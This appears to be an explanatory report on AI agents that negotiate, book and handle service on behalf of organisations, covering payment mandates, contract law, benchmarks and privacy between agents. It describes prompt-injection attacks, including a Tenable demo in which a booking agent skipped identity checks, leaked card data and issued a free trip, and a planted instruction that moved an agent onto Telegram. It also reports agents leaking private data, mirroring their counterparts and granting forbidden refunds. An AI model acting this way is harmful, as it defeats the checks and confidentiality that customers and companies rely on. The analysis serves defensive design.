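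Payment protocols let the other side check the limits too. The best documented is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed mainly for shopping. One example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is a person who asks an agent to buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100, then leaves it to work alone. In outline, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent drafts the conditions, such as which shoes, which shops and how much. The user approves and signs them on a screen that runs on ordinary software, not a language model. These signed conditions are called an open mandate.
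2. The open mandate includes the agent's public key, which ties it to that agent.
3. When the agent finds a suitable offer, the shop signs a record of the exact items and price.
4. The agent signs a closed mandate for that purchase and sends it along with the open one.
5. The shop's software checks the purchase against the user's conditions, and the payment companies check the amount. If a check fails, they refuse the purchase.

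AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so the shop doesn't rely on the agent's account of what it is authorised to do. If a planted instruction causes the agent to try to buy the wrong item, ordinary code should reject the purchase.

An outdated mandate is harder to catch. If the company in the server example had signed an open mandate for $20,000 on Monday, the seller's software could still accept it on Thursday unless it had expired or the company had revoked it. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and a sample mandate in the documentation lasts one hour. But if a negotiation takes several days, the mandate has to last several days too.

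A company could avoid this by letting its agent bargain without authority to buy and signing a mandate only after the agents agree on a price. Its system would check the current limit before signing and refuse the $18,000 deal. The mandate would also cover only the agreed price, so the supplier wouldn't learn the buyer's ceiling. AP2 has a mode like this, in which the user signs the final purchase. This approach requires a person, or a program the company trusts, to be available at the end of every negotiation.

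An open mandate can reveal more. AP2 sends the spending conditions to the payment companies and not to the shop, but one business can be both. A supplier that processes its own payments might therefore see the buyer's spending limit. The supplier would see it too late to affect the current deal, but could use it in the next negotiation.

Version 0.2 of AP2 doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, and its signed records provide evidence in a dispute but don't determine who bears the loss. The first version also focuses on payment methods such as credit and debit cards, whereas companies with a standing agreement often pay an invoice weeks after the goods arrive. A supplier could still use a purchase mandate to check such an order before accepting it.

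Reid and colleagues also list competing agent-payment products from Visa, Stripe and Mastercard, whose product is called Agent Pay. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports a step towards a common standard. On 28 April 2026, Google contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for secure logins, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a framework it developed with Google. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, says AP2 sets out who may do what and under which limits, and Verifiable Intent proves that the user agreed. Until suppliers settle on a standard, a buyer's agent may carry a valid mandate that a supplier's software can't read.

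### One delivery date, two meanings

A valid mandate doesn't help if the two sides understand the order differently. Suppose a buyer's warehouse will run out of a part on 16 October, so the buyer's agent orders 10,000 with a delivery date of 14 October. The buyer means the day the parts arrive, but the supplier's system treats the delivery date as the day they leave the factory. Transport takes nine days, so the parts arrive on 23 October, a week after the warehouse runs out.

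No automatic check would have stopped this order, because the price was within the mandate, the date was valid, and both companies stored the same date. Reid and colleagues call this a silent failure, because each agent acts correctly on its own reading. The buyer may notice nothing until 14 October, and the supplier's records will then show that it shipped on time.

Fixed fields would catch a missing or impossible date. They would also prevent this mistake if the form had separate fields for dispatch and arrival. But the form's designers have to anticipate each ambiguity, and a form that separates the two dates may still not show whether half the order can arrive late.

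Companies faced this problem long before language models, when using electronic data interchange (EDI), which lets their computers exchange orders and invoices in standard formats. A date in an EDI order normally comes with a code that shows whether it is for shipment or delivery. Staff at each company match the codes to fields in their own systems and usually test the connection before trading begins. But if a bargaining agent offers to take half the parts by 14 October and the rest "when convenient", there may be no code or agreed meaning for those terms.

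The International Chamber of Commerce's standard trade terms, called Incoterms, define where the seller's duty to deliver ends. Under Free Carrier, the seller delivers by handing the goods to the buyer's carrier or to another party the buyer names. Under Delivered at Place, the seller delivers when the goods are ready for unloading at the destination. Carriage Paid To is easier to misread, because the seller pays for transport to the destination but legally delivers when it hands the goods to the carrier. An agent that sees the supplier paying for the whole journey could easily mistake the delivery date for the arrival date. Incoterms also determine who bears the risk of damage in transit, but they don't set a date or specify which time zone a deadline uses.

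Reid and colleagues recommend that companies define words such as "delivery" and "authorise payment" in their shared agreement. They also suggest that both agents confirm the terms in a structured message before they commit. Repeating the fields would not reveal the error here, because both agents would send "delivery date: 14 October". It would help more if each agent described what it expected to happen. The buyer's agent would write that 10,000 parts will be at the warehouse by 14 October, and the supplier's agent would write that they will leave the factory by then.

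A language model should be better at this than older EDI software, because it can put a term into plain words and ask about it. But it may not do so unprompted. In CooperBench, one pair of coding agents never discussed the values their functions would use. Even if both agents agree that the date means arrival, the supplier's ordering system may store it in a field that the warehouse reads as the dispatch date. Companies therefore need to follow a test order all the way to the warehouse.

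Definitions also change. An earlier description of AP2 used the names Intent Mandate and Cart Mandate, which have since been dropped. Each mandate now carries a version label that software must match exactly, so if the versions differ, the software should visibly refuse the mandate instead of misreading it unnoticed. Two companies could label their shared definitions the same way, but trade between them would stop whenever one updated before the other.

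A supplier might also exploit an ambiguity. Reid and colleagues note that OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, lists semantic divergence as something an attacker could use. If a supplier's agent knows that the buyer takes "delivery" to mean arrival, it can promise an early delivery date by which the supplier will only have dispatched the goods. A written definition makes it harder for the supplier to claim an honest misunderstanding.

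Two agents can also end up with conflicting terms when their messages cross. *Hands-on Interaction-oriented Programming* (Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a buyer who asks for a quote on some figs and then promises to pay €10 before the quote arrives. The seller has already sent a quote for €20. Each message was valid when it was sent, but the order now has two prices, and neither agent could have prevented this by checking its own records.

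Chopra and colleagues avoid the problem by letting only the seller set the price. The buyer can accept or reject a quote but can't propose a different price for the same order. Bargaining requires both sides to propose prices, so each offer would need its own number and an acceptance would have to name the offer it accepts. The agents in the MACH Alliance's prototype take turns instead, and each side's software refuses a counteroffer once the deal has closed. Taking turns prevents crossed messages but lets one side stall by not replying.

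### When the law holds the organisation to the deal

In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which sets out rules for contracts that automated systems make. UNCITRAL (2025) contains the text and a guide to each article. A model law is a template for national legislation, so it has no force until a country enacts it. The UN General Assembly recommended in December 2024 that countries consider enacting it.

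Under article 5, a contract can't be invalid solely because no person reviewed what the system did. The rule covers deals between two agents and deals between an agent and a person, and it would defeat the finance manager's claim that a program can't make a contract. The article builds on a UN convention from 2005.

A contract can still fail for other reasons. UNCITRAL's guide gives the example of a contract that requires a person to take part. A buyer could therefore write into its standing agreement that orders above $10,000 need a named person's approval. The supplier would then know when to ask for approval, which it wouldn't if the limit were only in the buyer's own system. The buyer gives up some secrecy, but the threshold can be well below the most it would pay.

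Under Article 7, any procedure the companies have agreed on determines whose action the agent's acceptance was. Without one, the acceptance is attributed to whoever used the system to make it. UNCITRAL's guide lists several factors for identifying that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. When Walmart uses Pactum's software to negotiate, these factors point to Walmart, because it sets the limits and gets the goods.

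UNCITRAL treats automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality. A company can sometimes disown a deal that an employee made without authority. That argument is probably weaker when the deal was made by software treated as a tool, because the software's output counts as the output of whoever uses it. A surprising result doesn't by itself change this, so the $18,000 purchase would still be the buyer's action even though the agent exceeded its limit.

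Countries can choose whether to include Article 8, which stops the supplier from relying on the agent's action if two conditions are met: the buyer could not reasonably have expected the action, and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the buyer didn't expect it. The following invented cases show how these conditions might apply, though a court could see them differently.

| What happened | Could the buyer reasonably have expected it? | Should the supplier have known that the buyer didn't? | Likely result under article 8 |
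|---|---|---|---|
| The agent accepts $18,000 under an outdated limit | Arguably, because its own system checked only once | No, the limit was private | The supplier can rely on the deal |
| The agent offers $9,000 for a part that normally costs $90 | Probably not | Yes, the price is absurd | The supplier can't rely on it |
| The supplier plants an instruction that makes the agent accept a high price | Open to argument, because prompt injection is a known risk | Yes | The supplier probably can't rely on it |
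| An outsider plants the instruction | Open to argument | Probably not | The supplier can probably rely on it |

The article therefore protects a buyer against a supplier that takes advantage of an obvious malfunction, but does little about an ordinary overpayment.

The drafters disagreed about whether article 8 was necessary. According to UNCITRAL's guide, some thought that existing contract law could already deal with unexpected results, and that a special rule might interfere with national law and trade practice. Others thought that some countries would benefit from a rule to supplement their existing law. The drafters settled the disagreement by making the article optional, so a buyer and a supplier in different countries may face different rules.

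The drafters also considered how rules that depend on a party's knowledge or intent should apply to a deal in which no person took part. One suggestion was to look at how the company had designed the system and the circumstances in which it started using it, but the drafters left the question to judges. That approach works well for a simple pricing program, because someone chose the rule that produced the price. It works less well for a language model, whose instructions may show that the company wanted a low price without showing whether anyone foresaw a particular offer.

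Test results could then become important evidence. A company whose agent sometimes paid its full ceiling in tests, as the MACH Alliance's did, could hardly claim to be surprised when it happened in a real purchase. A company that didn't test may not be able to rely on its ignorance of something a few tests would have shown, because the first condition in article 8 depends on what the company could reasonably have expected.

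The same approach applies to statements agents make during a negotiation. UNCITRAL's guide counts statements and notices as actions, along with offers and acceptances. If a supplier's agent says 10,000 parts are in stock when there are only 4,000, article 7 attributes that statement to the supplier. Whether the supplier owes compensation depends on other law, such as a country's misrepresentation rules. Under article 10, the supplier can't escape those rules just because an automated system made the statement. The supplier may have a claim against the company that provided the agent, but that depends largely on their contract, and the Model Law doesn't cover it.

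The Model Law also doesn't settle what the delivery date meant. Under article 6, a contract can be valid even if its terms exist only as computer code, so a field called "delivery date" could be a binding term with no written definition. A court would have to interpret it under national law, and courts commonly consider the rest of the contract, earlier dealings between the companies and trade practice. If the buyer had accepted 20 earlier orders in which the date meant dispatch, it would struggle to argue that this one meant arrival. In some legal systems, a serious enough misunderstanding can mean there was no contract, but that wouldn't help a buyer that has already run out of stock.

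Companies can settle many of these questions in advance, because what the parties have agreed overrides both article 7 and article 8. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting model terms for this, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, for the European Law Institute (ELI), which proposes legal reforms. The May 2026 version is a working draft that the institute hasn't approved. In 2025, the institute adopted separate rules for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers.

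Letting companies agree on different terms also favours the stronger one. A large buyer could insist that no order above its internal limit is binding, even if the supplier had no way to know the limit. A small supplier that accepted this term would bear any loss caused by the buyer's outdated permissions, unless it refused to ship anything without a fresh mandate for the exact price.

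## Customer-service and travel-booking agents that serve a known organisation

Airlines, hotels and insurers publish their terms and rarely negotiate them with individual customers, so a customer's agent has to work within them. The company's service agent answers questions and handles refunds and account changes, while its booking agent sells and alters reservations. A customer counts as known if the company can link a request to an account holder who has accepted its terms, such as an employer with a corporate travel account.

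Companies already run agents like these. Reid and colleagues name Harmony, which keeps account histories and can issue refunds for the radio company SiriusXM, and Nemo, which assesses simple claims for the insurer Allianz. HappyRobot, whose clients include DHL and Ryder, makes the freight-booking agents mentioned earlier. The evidence for all three comes from the involved companies' own announcements and product pages, which show that the agents are in use but not how often they get a case right.

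### One trip, three arrangements

The contractor who needed to fly to a conference in Sydney illustrates what an account adds. Suppose the contractor lives in Brisbane, the company's head office is in Melbourne, and contractors must fly economy.

The company's assistant could pass the request to the company's own booking agent. If that agent buys a business-class ticket from Melbourne, the company can read both agents' logs, find the wrong assumption and correct the agent's instructions. The company still has to ask the airline to change the ticket.

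The assistant could instead send the request to a travel company's agent through a corporate account. The login identifies the employer, and the agreed terms set who pays, which fares staff may book and who bears the cost of a mistake. If the ticket is wrong, the employer knows whom to call and can cite the contract.

Identity matters much more for some requests than for others. The same travel company can still sell a ticket to an agent with no login if the agent pays up front. But it shouldn't tell that agent which hotel the contractor is staying in or let it cancel the return flight, because the company can't tell the contractor's assistant from a stalker's.

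| | Employer's own booking agent | Travel company, with an account | Travel company, no identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | A worker on file | An employer with a login | Unknown |
| Which rules apply | The employer's travel policy | The agreed terms, which can include that policy | The public conditions of sale |
| What the agent can safely do | Book and change trips | Book and change that employer's trips | Sell prepaid tickets and answer general questions |
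| Who sorts out a wrong ticket | The employer, with the airline | Both companies, under their agreement | Whoever paid, if they can prove it |

Customers can also have recourse outside the contract. For example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave them wrong information about bereavement fares.

A valid login doesn't make the request correct, though. If the assistant mistakenly asks for business class from Melbourne, the travel company receives a wrong order from a genuine customer. An attacker can also place orders through that login by planting an instruction in an email the assistant reads. In both cases the travel company sees a valid account, a valid payment method and a plausible trip.

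To catch these orders, the travel company has to check the request as well as the account. It could compare the departure city with the traveller's home address, or text the traveller at a number already on file before issuing an expensive ticket. Each check delays honest customers, so it makes sense to reserve the text message for orders that are expensive or hard to reverse.

### How an agent fills a gap

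The contractor named the conference in a message and asked for two nights in a hotel near the venue. The booking agent could look up the dates and the address, but it guessed the contractor's home airport and the fare class their contract allows, because no website lists either.

An agent's wrong guess is hard to notice when the same guess is usually right. If 95% of a company's trips start from head office, an agent that always assumes this will make 100 mistakes in 2,000 bookings. The mistakes will affect contractors, new starters and people in branch offices, while the agent's overall accuracy looks good. In a study by Cemri and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents, including cases where an agent didn't ask for clarification or withheld information.

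A structured handoff stops the booking agent from guessing, but the assistant can still guess in order to complete the form. The booking agent would then receive "Melbourne" and have no way to tell whether the contractor said it. One remedy is to record where each value came from:

```json
{
  "departure_airport": {"value": "MEL", "source": "inferred"},
  "cabin_class":       {"value": "economy", "source": "travel_policy"}
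}
```

Ordinary software could then refuse to buy a ticket while an important field is marked as inferred. Reid and colleagues suggest logging what each agent inferred so that an investigator can trace a mistake afterwards. Putting the same information in the form would catch some mistakes before the purchase. But a language model could mark its own guess as something the traveller said, so it's safer for a program to copy the value directly from the traveller's answer or staff record.

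Too many questions can make an agent no more convenient than the airline's website. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) studies this problem with simulated airline customers whose first message may only ask to cancel a booking, without giving a name or booking number. The agent can ask questions or generate an interface for the customer to fill in. A sensible rule would be to ask about the airport, because a mistake there is expensive, and use a default for the seat, which the traveller can change later.

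### Helping the customer and keeping the policy

A service agent has to satisfy a customer who wants a refund and a company whose policy may forbid one. Reid and colleagues note that developers train language models to be agreeable, which can make the models give in too easily. Customers will probably complain if they are denied a refund they are owed, but nobody complains about receiving one they aren't owed. A company that judges its agent by complaints may therefore end up with one that grants too many refunds.

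Sometimes the agent can satisfy both the customer and the organisation by finding a loophole. Suppose an airline doesn't let passengers change the date of a basic ticket, but lets them upgrade any ticket and change the date of an upgraded one. A passenger with a basic ticket asks to fly two days later than booked. The agent could refuse, or it could offer to upgrade the ticket and then change the date.

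Whether this is good service depends on the reason for the airline's rule, which a policy manual often doesn't give. If the airline wants passengers to pay for flexibility, the upgrade fee achieves that. If it wants basic passengers to stay on their original flights so that it can plan, the agent has defeated the rule's purpose. A human employee might find the same route and use it for one upset passenger, but an agent can offer it to thousands of people in a day. The airline could have the agent refer unusual combinations to a person, although the passenger might then wait hours for something the rules plainly permit.

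The τ-bench family of benchmarks tests whether an agent can serve a customer without breaking the company's rules. Sierra, which maintains the benchmarks, sells customer-service agents to companies including SiriusXM. In an airline task, a language model with private instructions plays the customer. The agent receives the airline's policy manual and tools to look up the customer, search for flights and make or change a booking. When the conversation ends, a program compares the airline's database with the correct final state, and may also check that the agent told the customer certain facts.

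Later versions add other difficulties. τ²-bench includes telecoms tasks in which the customer also has tools, so the agent has to guide them through changes to their own device. *τ-Voice* (2026) turns the tasks into spoken conversations. Sierra reports that voice agents do worse than text agents even with perfect audio, and that they most often fail at authentication. If the agent mishears a name or email address, it can't find an existing customer's account.

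Comparing databases makes grading easy and objective, but it can be too strict on some tasks and too lenient on others. An agent that used the upgrade loophole would leave a different booking from the one in the answer key, so it would fail unless the task's designers had anticipated that solution. When a customer asks for a refund the policy forbids, the right response leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that never replies would also pass. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) cites earlier work that found tasks in the original τ-bench that an agent could pass by doing nothing.

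### What the airline scores show

In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 35% of the original airline tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran later models on 50 of these tasks with a single general-purpose agent program. Claude Opus 4.1 completed 54%, GPT-5 30% and GPT-4.1 16%. GPT-4.1 scored less than half as high as its predecessor, GPT-4o, probably more because of the software around the models than because of the models themselves.

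*Benchmark*, on Princeton HAL's leaderboard website, reports that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. The best agent completes 83.1% of the other 26.

The most recent figure comes from *Benchmarks* by OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. As of 6 November 2026, the top score among 142 models on τ²-bench's airline tasks was 80.0%.

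| Test | Agent or model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original airline tasks, 2024 | GPT-4o | About 35% |
| *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, original tasks | Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Princeton HAL, 26 cleaned tasks | Best listed | 83.1% |
| OpenRouter, τ²-bench airline tasks | Best of 142 models | 80.0% |

These figures don't form a clean trend, because both the tasks and the software changed. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* also says the service uses the test mainly to compare the companies that host a model, since most models now do fairly well on it. If OpenRouter's version still contains some of the faulty tasks, even a perfect agent would score below 100%. But a top score near 80% suggests that an airline shouldn't let an agent change bookings without further checks.

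How many tasks an agent completes is related to how well it follows policy, but an agent that completes more tasks can still comply less. Princeton HAL's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives the most accurate agent a compliance score of 0.98 out of 1. Among the less accurate agents, one that completes 72.3% of the tasks scores 0.86, while another that completes 59.2% scores 0.92. A company that chose between those two on task completion alone would get the one that breaks its rules more often.

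### Eight customers with the same problem

An average success rate can hide how inconsistent an agent is, so τ-bench also reports pass^*k*, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all of *k* independent attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, that chance is *p*^*k*, so an agent with a 90% success rate per attempt would succeed in all of eight attempts 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of the time.

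| Success per attempt | Chance that all eight succeed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

For an airline, the eight attempts are eight customers with the same problem. If the agent is right 90% of the time, there is a better than even chance that at least one customer gets a wrong answer, and customers who compare their answers will want to know why the airline treated them differently.

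The calculation assumes that every task is equally hard. If an agent always completes 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other ten, it also averages 90%, but its score for eight attempts is 90% rather than 43%. Real agents fall between these two cases. GPT-4o completed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks per attempt in 2024, which would give 2% for eight attempts if every task were equally hard. The measured figure was about 25%, so many of its failures must have been on the same tasks.

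Clustered failures are easier for a company to manage than random ones. If the agent always gets multi-city tickets wrong, the company can send those customers to a person, but if it fails one customer in ten at random, the company can't tell which customers to send. A consistent agent can still perform poorly, however. In Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent that completes only 32.1% of the tasks has more consistent outcomes than one that completes 80.8%, presumably because it fails the same ones each time.

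### When the caller is also an agent

τ-bench's simulated customers stand in for people. A customer's agent behaves differently in several ways, starting with its patience. A person who can't get a refund usually gives up after a few calls, but an agent can keep trying all night at almost no cost.

Suppose the company's agent wrongly grants a forbidden refund in 2% of conversations. A customer who asks once has a 2% chance of getting the refund, but a customer's agent that starts 50 separate conversations has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of getting it at least once. The same persistence would help the customer's agent search the published conditions for loopholes.

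The company can reduce this risk by recording each refusal against the booking, so that the next conversation starts from the earlier decision. This works even if the caller hides its identity, because it still has to give a booking number to get a refund. But a customer who later finds a missing receipt needs a way to reopen the case, and a persistent agent will try to use it too.

Long conversations can also lead an agent to abandon its role. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) describes conversations between two agents, with no person steering, in which one agent sometimes starts to mirror the other. A traveller's agent that set out to get a refund might start arguing the airline's case, apologising for the delay and explaining why the fare isn't refundable, and the traveller could end up with nothing.

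Salesforce researchers ran more than 2,500 conversations with models from several major providers. Echoing occurred in up to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the subject. Advanced reasoning models still echoed in 32.8% of conversations, and more reasoning effort didn't help. Echoing tended to appear after each agent had taken about seven turns. Requiring structured responses at selected points cut the rate to 9%. Newer models may do better, but a short form is still a sensible choice for a simple refund because it gives the agents less conversation in which to drift.

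A customer's agent may also ask the company's agent to continue the exchange elsewhere, such as by following a link or switching to another messaging service. Reid and colleagues call this substrate escape. The company's filters and logs may not cover the new channel, so an exchange that began under agreed terms continues without those terms. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs, which used a planted instruction to make an OpenClaw agent accept messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram.

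The usual defence is to let the agent connect only to a fixed list of services. This would also block reasonable requests, such as a stranded passenger with a weak connection asking for updates by text message. The airline can meet that request by sending the texts itself, to the number already on the booking.

### Rules that exist only as instructions

The security firm Tenable showed that a booking agent can be made to break its rules when they are only written instructions. According to SecurityBrief UK, its researchers built a travel agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom agents, and gave it invented customer records, including credit card details. They instructed it to verify a customer's identity before sharing information or changing a booking, then used prompt injection to take over its workflow. Ynet's *Free flights, leaking credit card data* reports that the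 agent skipped the identity check, disclosed payment data and gave away a free trip.

Tenable built the target itself, so the demonstration doesn't show how many real booking agents have the same weakness. But it shows why the identity check belongs in ordinary software. If the booking system releases a record only after the customer has logged in, a persuasive message to the agent can't get it released. The system can also take the fare from the airline's price list, so the agent can't change it. These restrictions make the agent less flexible, and a customer who has lost access to their account will need a person's help.

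### Many agents after the same seats

Agents that each behave reasonably can still cause problems together. Suppose an airline cancels a flight with 180 passengers, and three later flights have 40 free seats each. Every passenger's agent tries to hold one seat on each flight while its traveller decides. The first 40 agents hold all 120 seats, and the other 140 passengers find none available. Once those 40 travellers choose, 80 seats are released and the remaining agents compete for them.

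The airline could allow one hold per passenger, which it can enforce because it knows who was on the cancelled flight. The fastest agents would still get the best seats, and passengers without an agent would probably come last. To stop speed from deciding who travels, the airline could collect requests for ten minutes and then allocate the seats together, giving priority to people with connections or medical needs, though everyone would have to wait for an answer.

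Prices can make the rush worse. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical market for insurance or energy in which one seller's small price cut attracts many customers' agents at once. If the seller responds by raising its price, the agents all leave for the next-cheapest seller, which then raises its price too. Airline fares that rise as seats sell could send rebooking agents from flight to flight in a similar way. Nobody has yet documented this with language-model agents. A company's tests may not reveal it either, because, as Reid and colleagues point out, a booking agent tested alongside a handful of others may face dozens of competitors six months later.

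### Whether a company can refuse customers' agents

A company worried about all this might prefer to keep customers' agents out. Amazon tried to do so with Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can log into a customer's Amazon account and shop for them. Amazon objected to the assistant even though it knew which customer the assistant was serving.

According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products weren't authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to add a label to the assistant's web requests that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and its Californian counterpart.

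The courts disagreed about whether the customer's permission was enough. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the district court sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026, finding that Amazon hadn't authorised the access and that it didn't matter whether the customer had. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the appeals court paused the resulting ban before it took effect.

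On 4 August, the appeals court threw out the ban, finding that Amazon was unlikely to win on either anti-hacking claim, according to Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes a passage explaining that the assistant can't operate wholly independently. It sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and relies on both the user's direction and the servers' instructions. On that view, the assistant is more like a tool the customer uses than an intruder.

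The decision concerned only a temporary ban, so it didn't settle the lawsuit. Retail Insight Network (2026) reports that the court limited its ruling to the facts before it and set no broader rule about AI agents or liability under other laws. A company may still be able to enforce its terms of use as a contract or block agents by technical means. An agent that works without the customer's authorisation or direction would raise different questions.

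Blocking agents is difficult if they don't identify themselves. Reid and colleagues list Web Bot Auth, a way for an agent to declare its identity in its web requests, but there is little reason to use it if declared agents are refused. A company could make disclosure worthwhile by giving declared agents faster access while limiting what they can do. An airline might let a logged-in customer's agent check flight times and request a new seat, but ask the customer to confirm a cancellation. Refusing every agent would be simpler, but it would shut out customers who use one because they find the website hard to read or can't spend an hour on hold.

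## Confidential information in conversations between agents

An airline that accepts customers' agents still has to decide what its own agent may tell them, and customers have to decide what their agents may tell the airline. Agents have to disclose some information, since they can't book a room, for example, without giving a name and dates. In *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), agents with separate private calendars scheduled meetings together. Agents that withheld information to protect privacy could leave the others without what they needed to share the inconvenience fairly.

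An agent that has to share some facts tends to share too many. Reid and colleagues say that even agents told to withhold private information routinely disclose it while trying to be useful, for example when they explain their decisions. An agent turning down a 7 am flight might say that its traveller has a hospital appointment, when "7 am doesn't suit" would have been enough.

### When a disclosure is appropriate

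Under contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a disclosure is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) gives the example of a patient who tells a doctor about an illness, which fits those norms, whereas the doctor telling the patient's employer would break them. An agent therefore needs to know who is asking and why, as well as which facts are secret.

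Suppose the contractor flying to Sydney has diabetes and carries insulin that must stay cold. The hotel needs to know that the room must have a fridge, but it doesn't need the diagnosis.

A buyer's price ceiling isn't personal, and the company's auditors can see it, but the supplier shouldn't.

A coding agent working in a company's private repository may find a bug in an open-source library. The library's maintainers need a few lines of code that reproduce the bug. If the agent instead pastes the whole error log into the bug report, it may publish the names of internal servers or customers.

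The theory is less helpful where no norm exists yet. A travel company's agent might tell a hotel which bank a guest works for, to get the bank's corporate rate. Some guests would expect this and others would object. Companies that let their agents deal with each other will have to settle many such questions themselves.

### Why agents share too much

Reid and colleagues give two causes. The first is that developers train most language models to serve one user at a time. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual chat format has a single role for the user. When several people use the same agent, the software puts all their messages into that role and labels each message with a name. The format doesn't mark a fact as belonging to one person and off limits to another. A travel company's agent that handled two rival employers in one conversation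 history could therefore use one employer's plans to answer the other.

The second cause is free text, which lets an agent include details that a booking form might have no field for, such as a diagnosis. The receiving agent also can't tell which details the sender meant to include, so it may pass them all on.

The documents that agents work from add to the problem because they can mix information an agent should share with information it should keep private. In one of Gomaa and colleagues' invented emails, a woman lists what she and her partner need in their first home, then mentions their fertility appointment. An estate agent should know what they need in a home but not about the appointment, and an AI agent that retrieves the email gets both.

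### Accidental leaks

An agent can leak information that nobody asked for. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents for this on 936 office tasks in applications such as email, calendars and Slack. In one task, an HR employee asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. The agent found a sensitive background check and disclosed it to the manager.

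All the agents completed more than 93% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code leaked least often, revealing at least one protected item in 32.5% of tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 94.4%.

These figures don't measure how often agents leak in ordinary work. Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to encourage oversharing, for instance by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak. They also didn't give the tested agents the privacy rules.

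On average, the agents leaked 17.1% of the credit card details they were supposed to protect, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. They seem to be better at recognising data that looks secret than at judging who should receive it. This is a particular problem for travel companies, whose agents routinely handle booking details.

The software around the model also affected how often it leaked confidential information. Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw. Testing an agent only once on each task can miss leaks. Over five attempts at each task, Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once on 46.0% of the tasks.

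Privacy instructions may not be enough to stop agents from disclosing confidential information. Mireshghallah and colleagues tested earlier models in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023), partly by having them summarise meetings involving several people and kinds of information. According to Reid and colleagues, the models leaked private information roughly 40% of the time, even when explicitly told to protect it. That figure is too old to apply to current models. But the models disclosed more as the tests became more realistic, which is a reason to be wary of good results on simple tests.

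### Counterparties that ask

A hotel's agent might ask about a guest's plans because the hotel wants to sell tours. Gomaa and colleagues tested how assistants handle more intrusive questions. In their benchmark, an assistant plans a trip, buys insurance or looks for a home with the help of a service provider's agent, which also tries to collect private facts and always gives a plausible reason for asking. For example, it might say that details of family visits will help it find a suitable guest room. The assistant can safely answer that the family needs a guest room, but it leaks private information if it adds that Lisa's parents visit every month from Vancouver.

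In travel planning, these attempts succeeded 88.5% of the time against GPT-5, 55.8% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 27.6% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more because they use more personal detail to make a good plan. The results only partly support this, since Sonnet 4 completed almost as much of the plan as GPT-5 (95% compared with 97%) but leaked far less.

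Agents are more likely to reveal confidential information when the question fits the subject of the conversation. Sonnet 4 disclosed health information in 96% of attempts when the other agent sold insurance, compared with about half of a small sample of attempts when the other agent dealt in property.

All these models date from 2025, and the provider's agent was an attacker in every privacy test, so the rates show what a determined agent could get out of an unprotected assistant, not what a typical hotel's agent would learn. *MAGPIE* (2025) is closer to ordinary business, with 200 negotiations in which the other agents aren't malicious and the private facts matter to the task. *PiSAs* (2026) criticises MAGPIE for attaching a penalty to each private fact instead of judging who may receive it. On that view, MAGPIE tests whether agents can keep secrets more than whether they respect contextual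 integrity.

Long conversations give a counterparty more chances to extract confidential information. Yang and colleagues put one agent in charge of confidential material, such as a salary database, that only some users were allowed to see. Some of the unauthorised users falsely claimed to have permission. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 out of 100 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. If every round had been as safe as the first, the score would have been about 97 after ten rounds (0.997¹⁰), so the later rounds were riskier. A company that tests its agent with a single question would miss this increase in risk.

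An agent can protect information by refusing nearly every request, but that makes it less useful. Yang and colleagues therefore also scored how well each model served users who had permission.

| Model | Privacy score | Usefulness to authorised users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |

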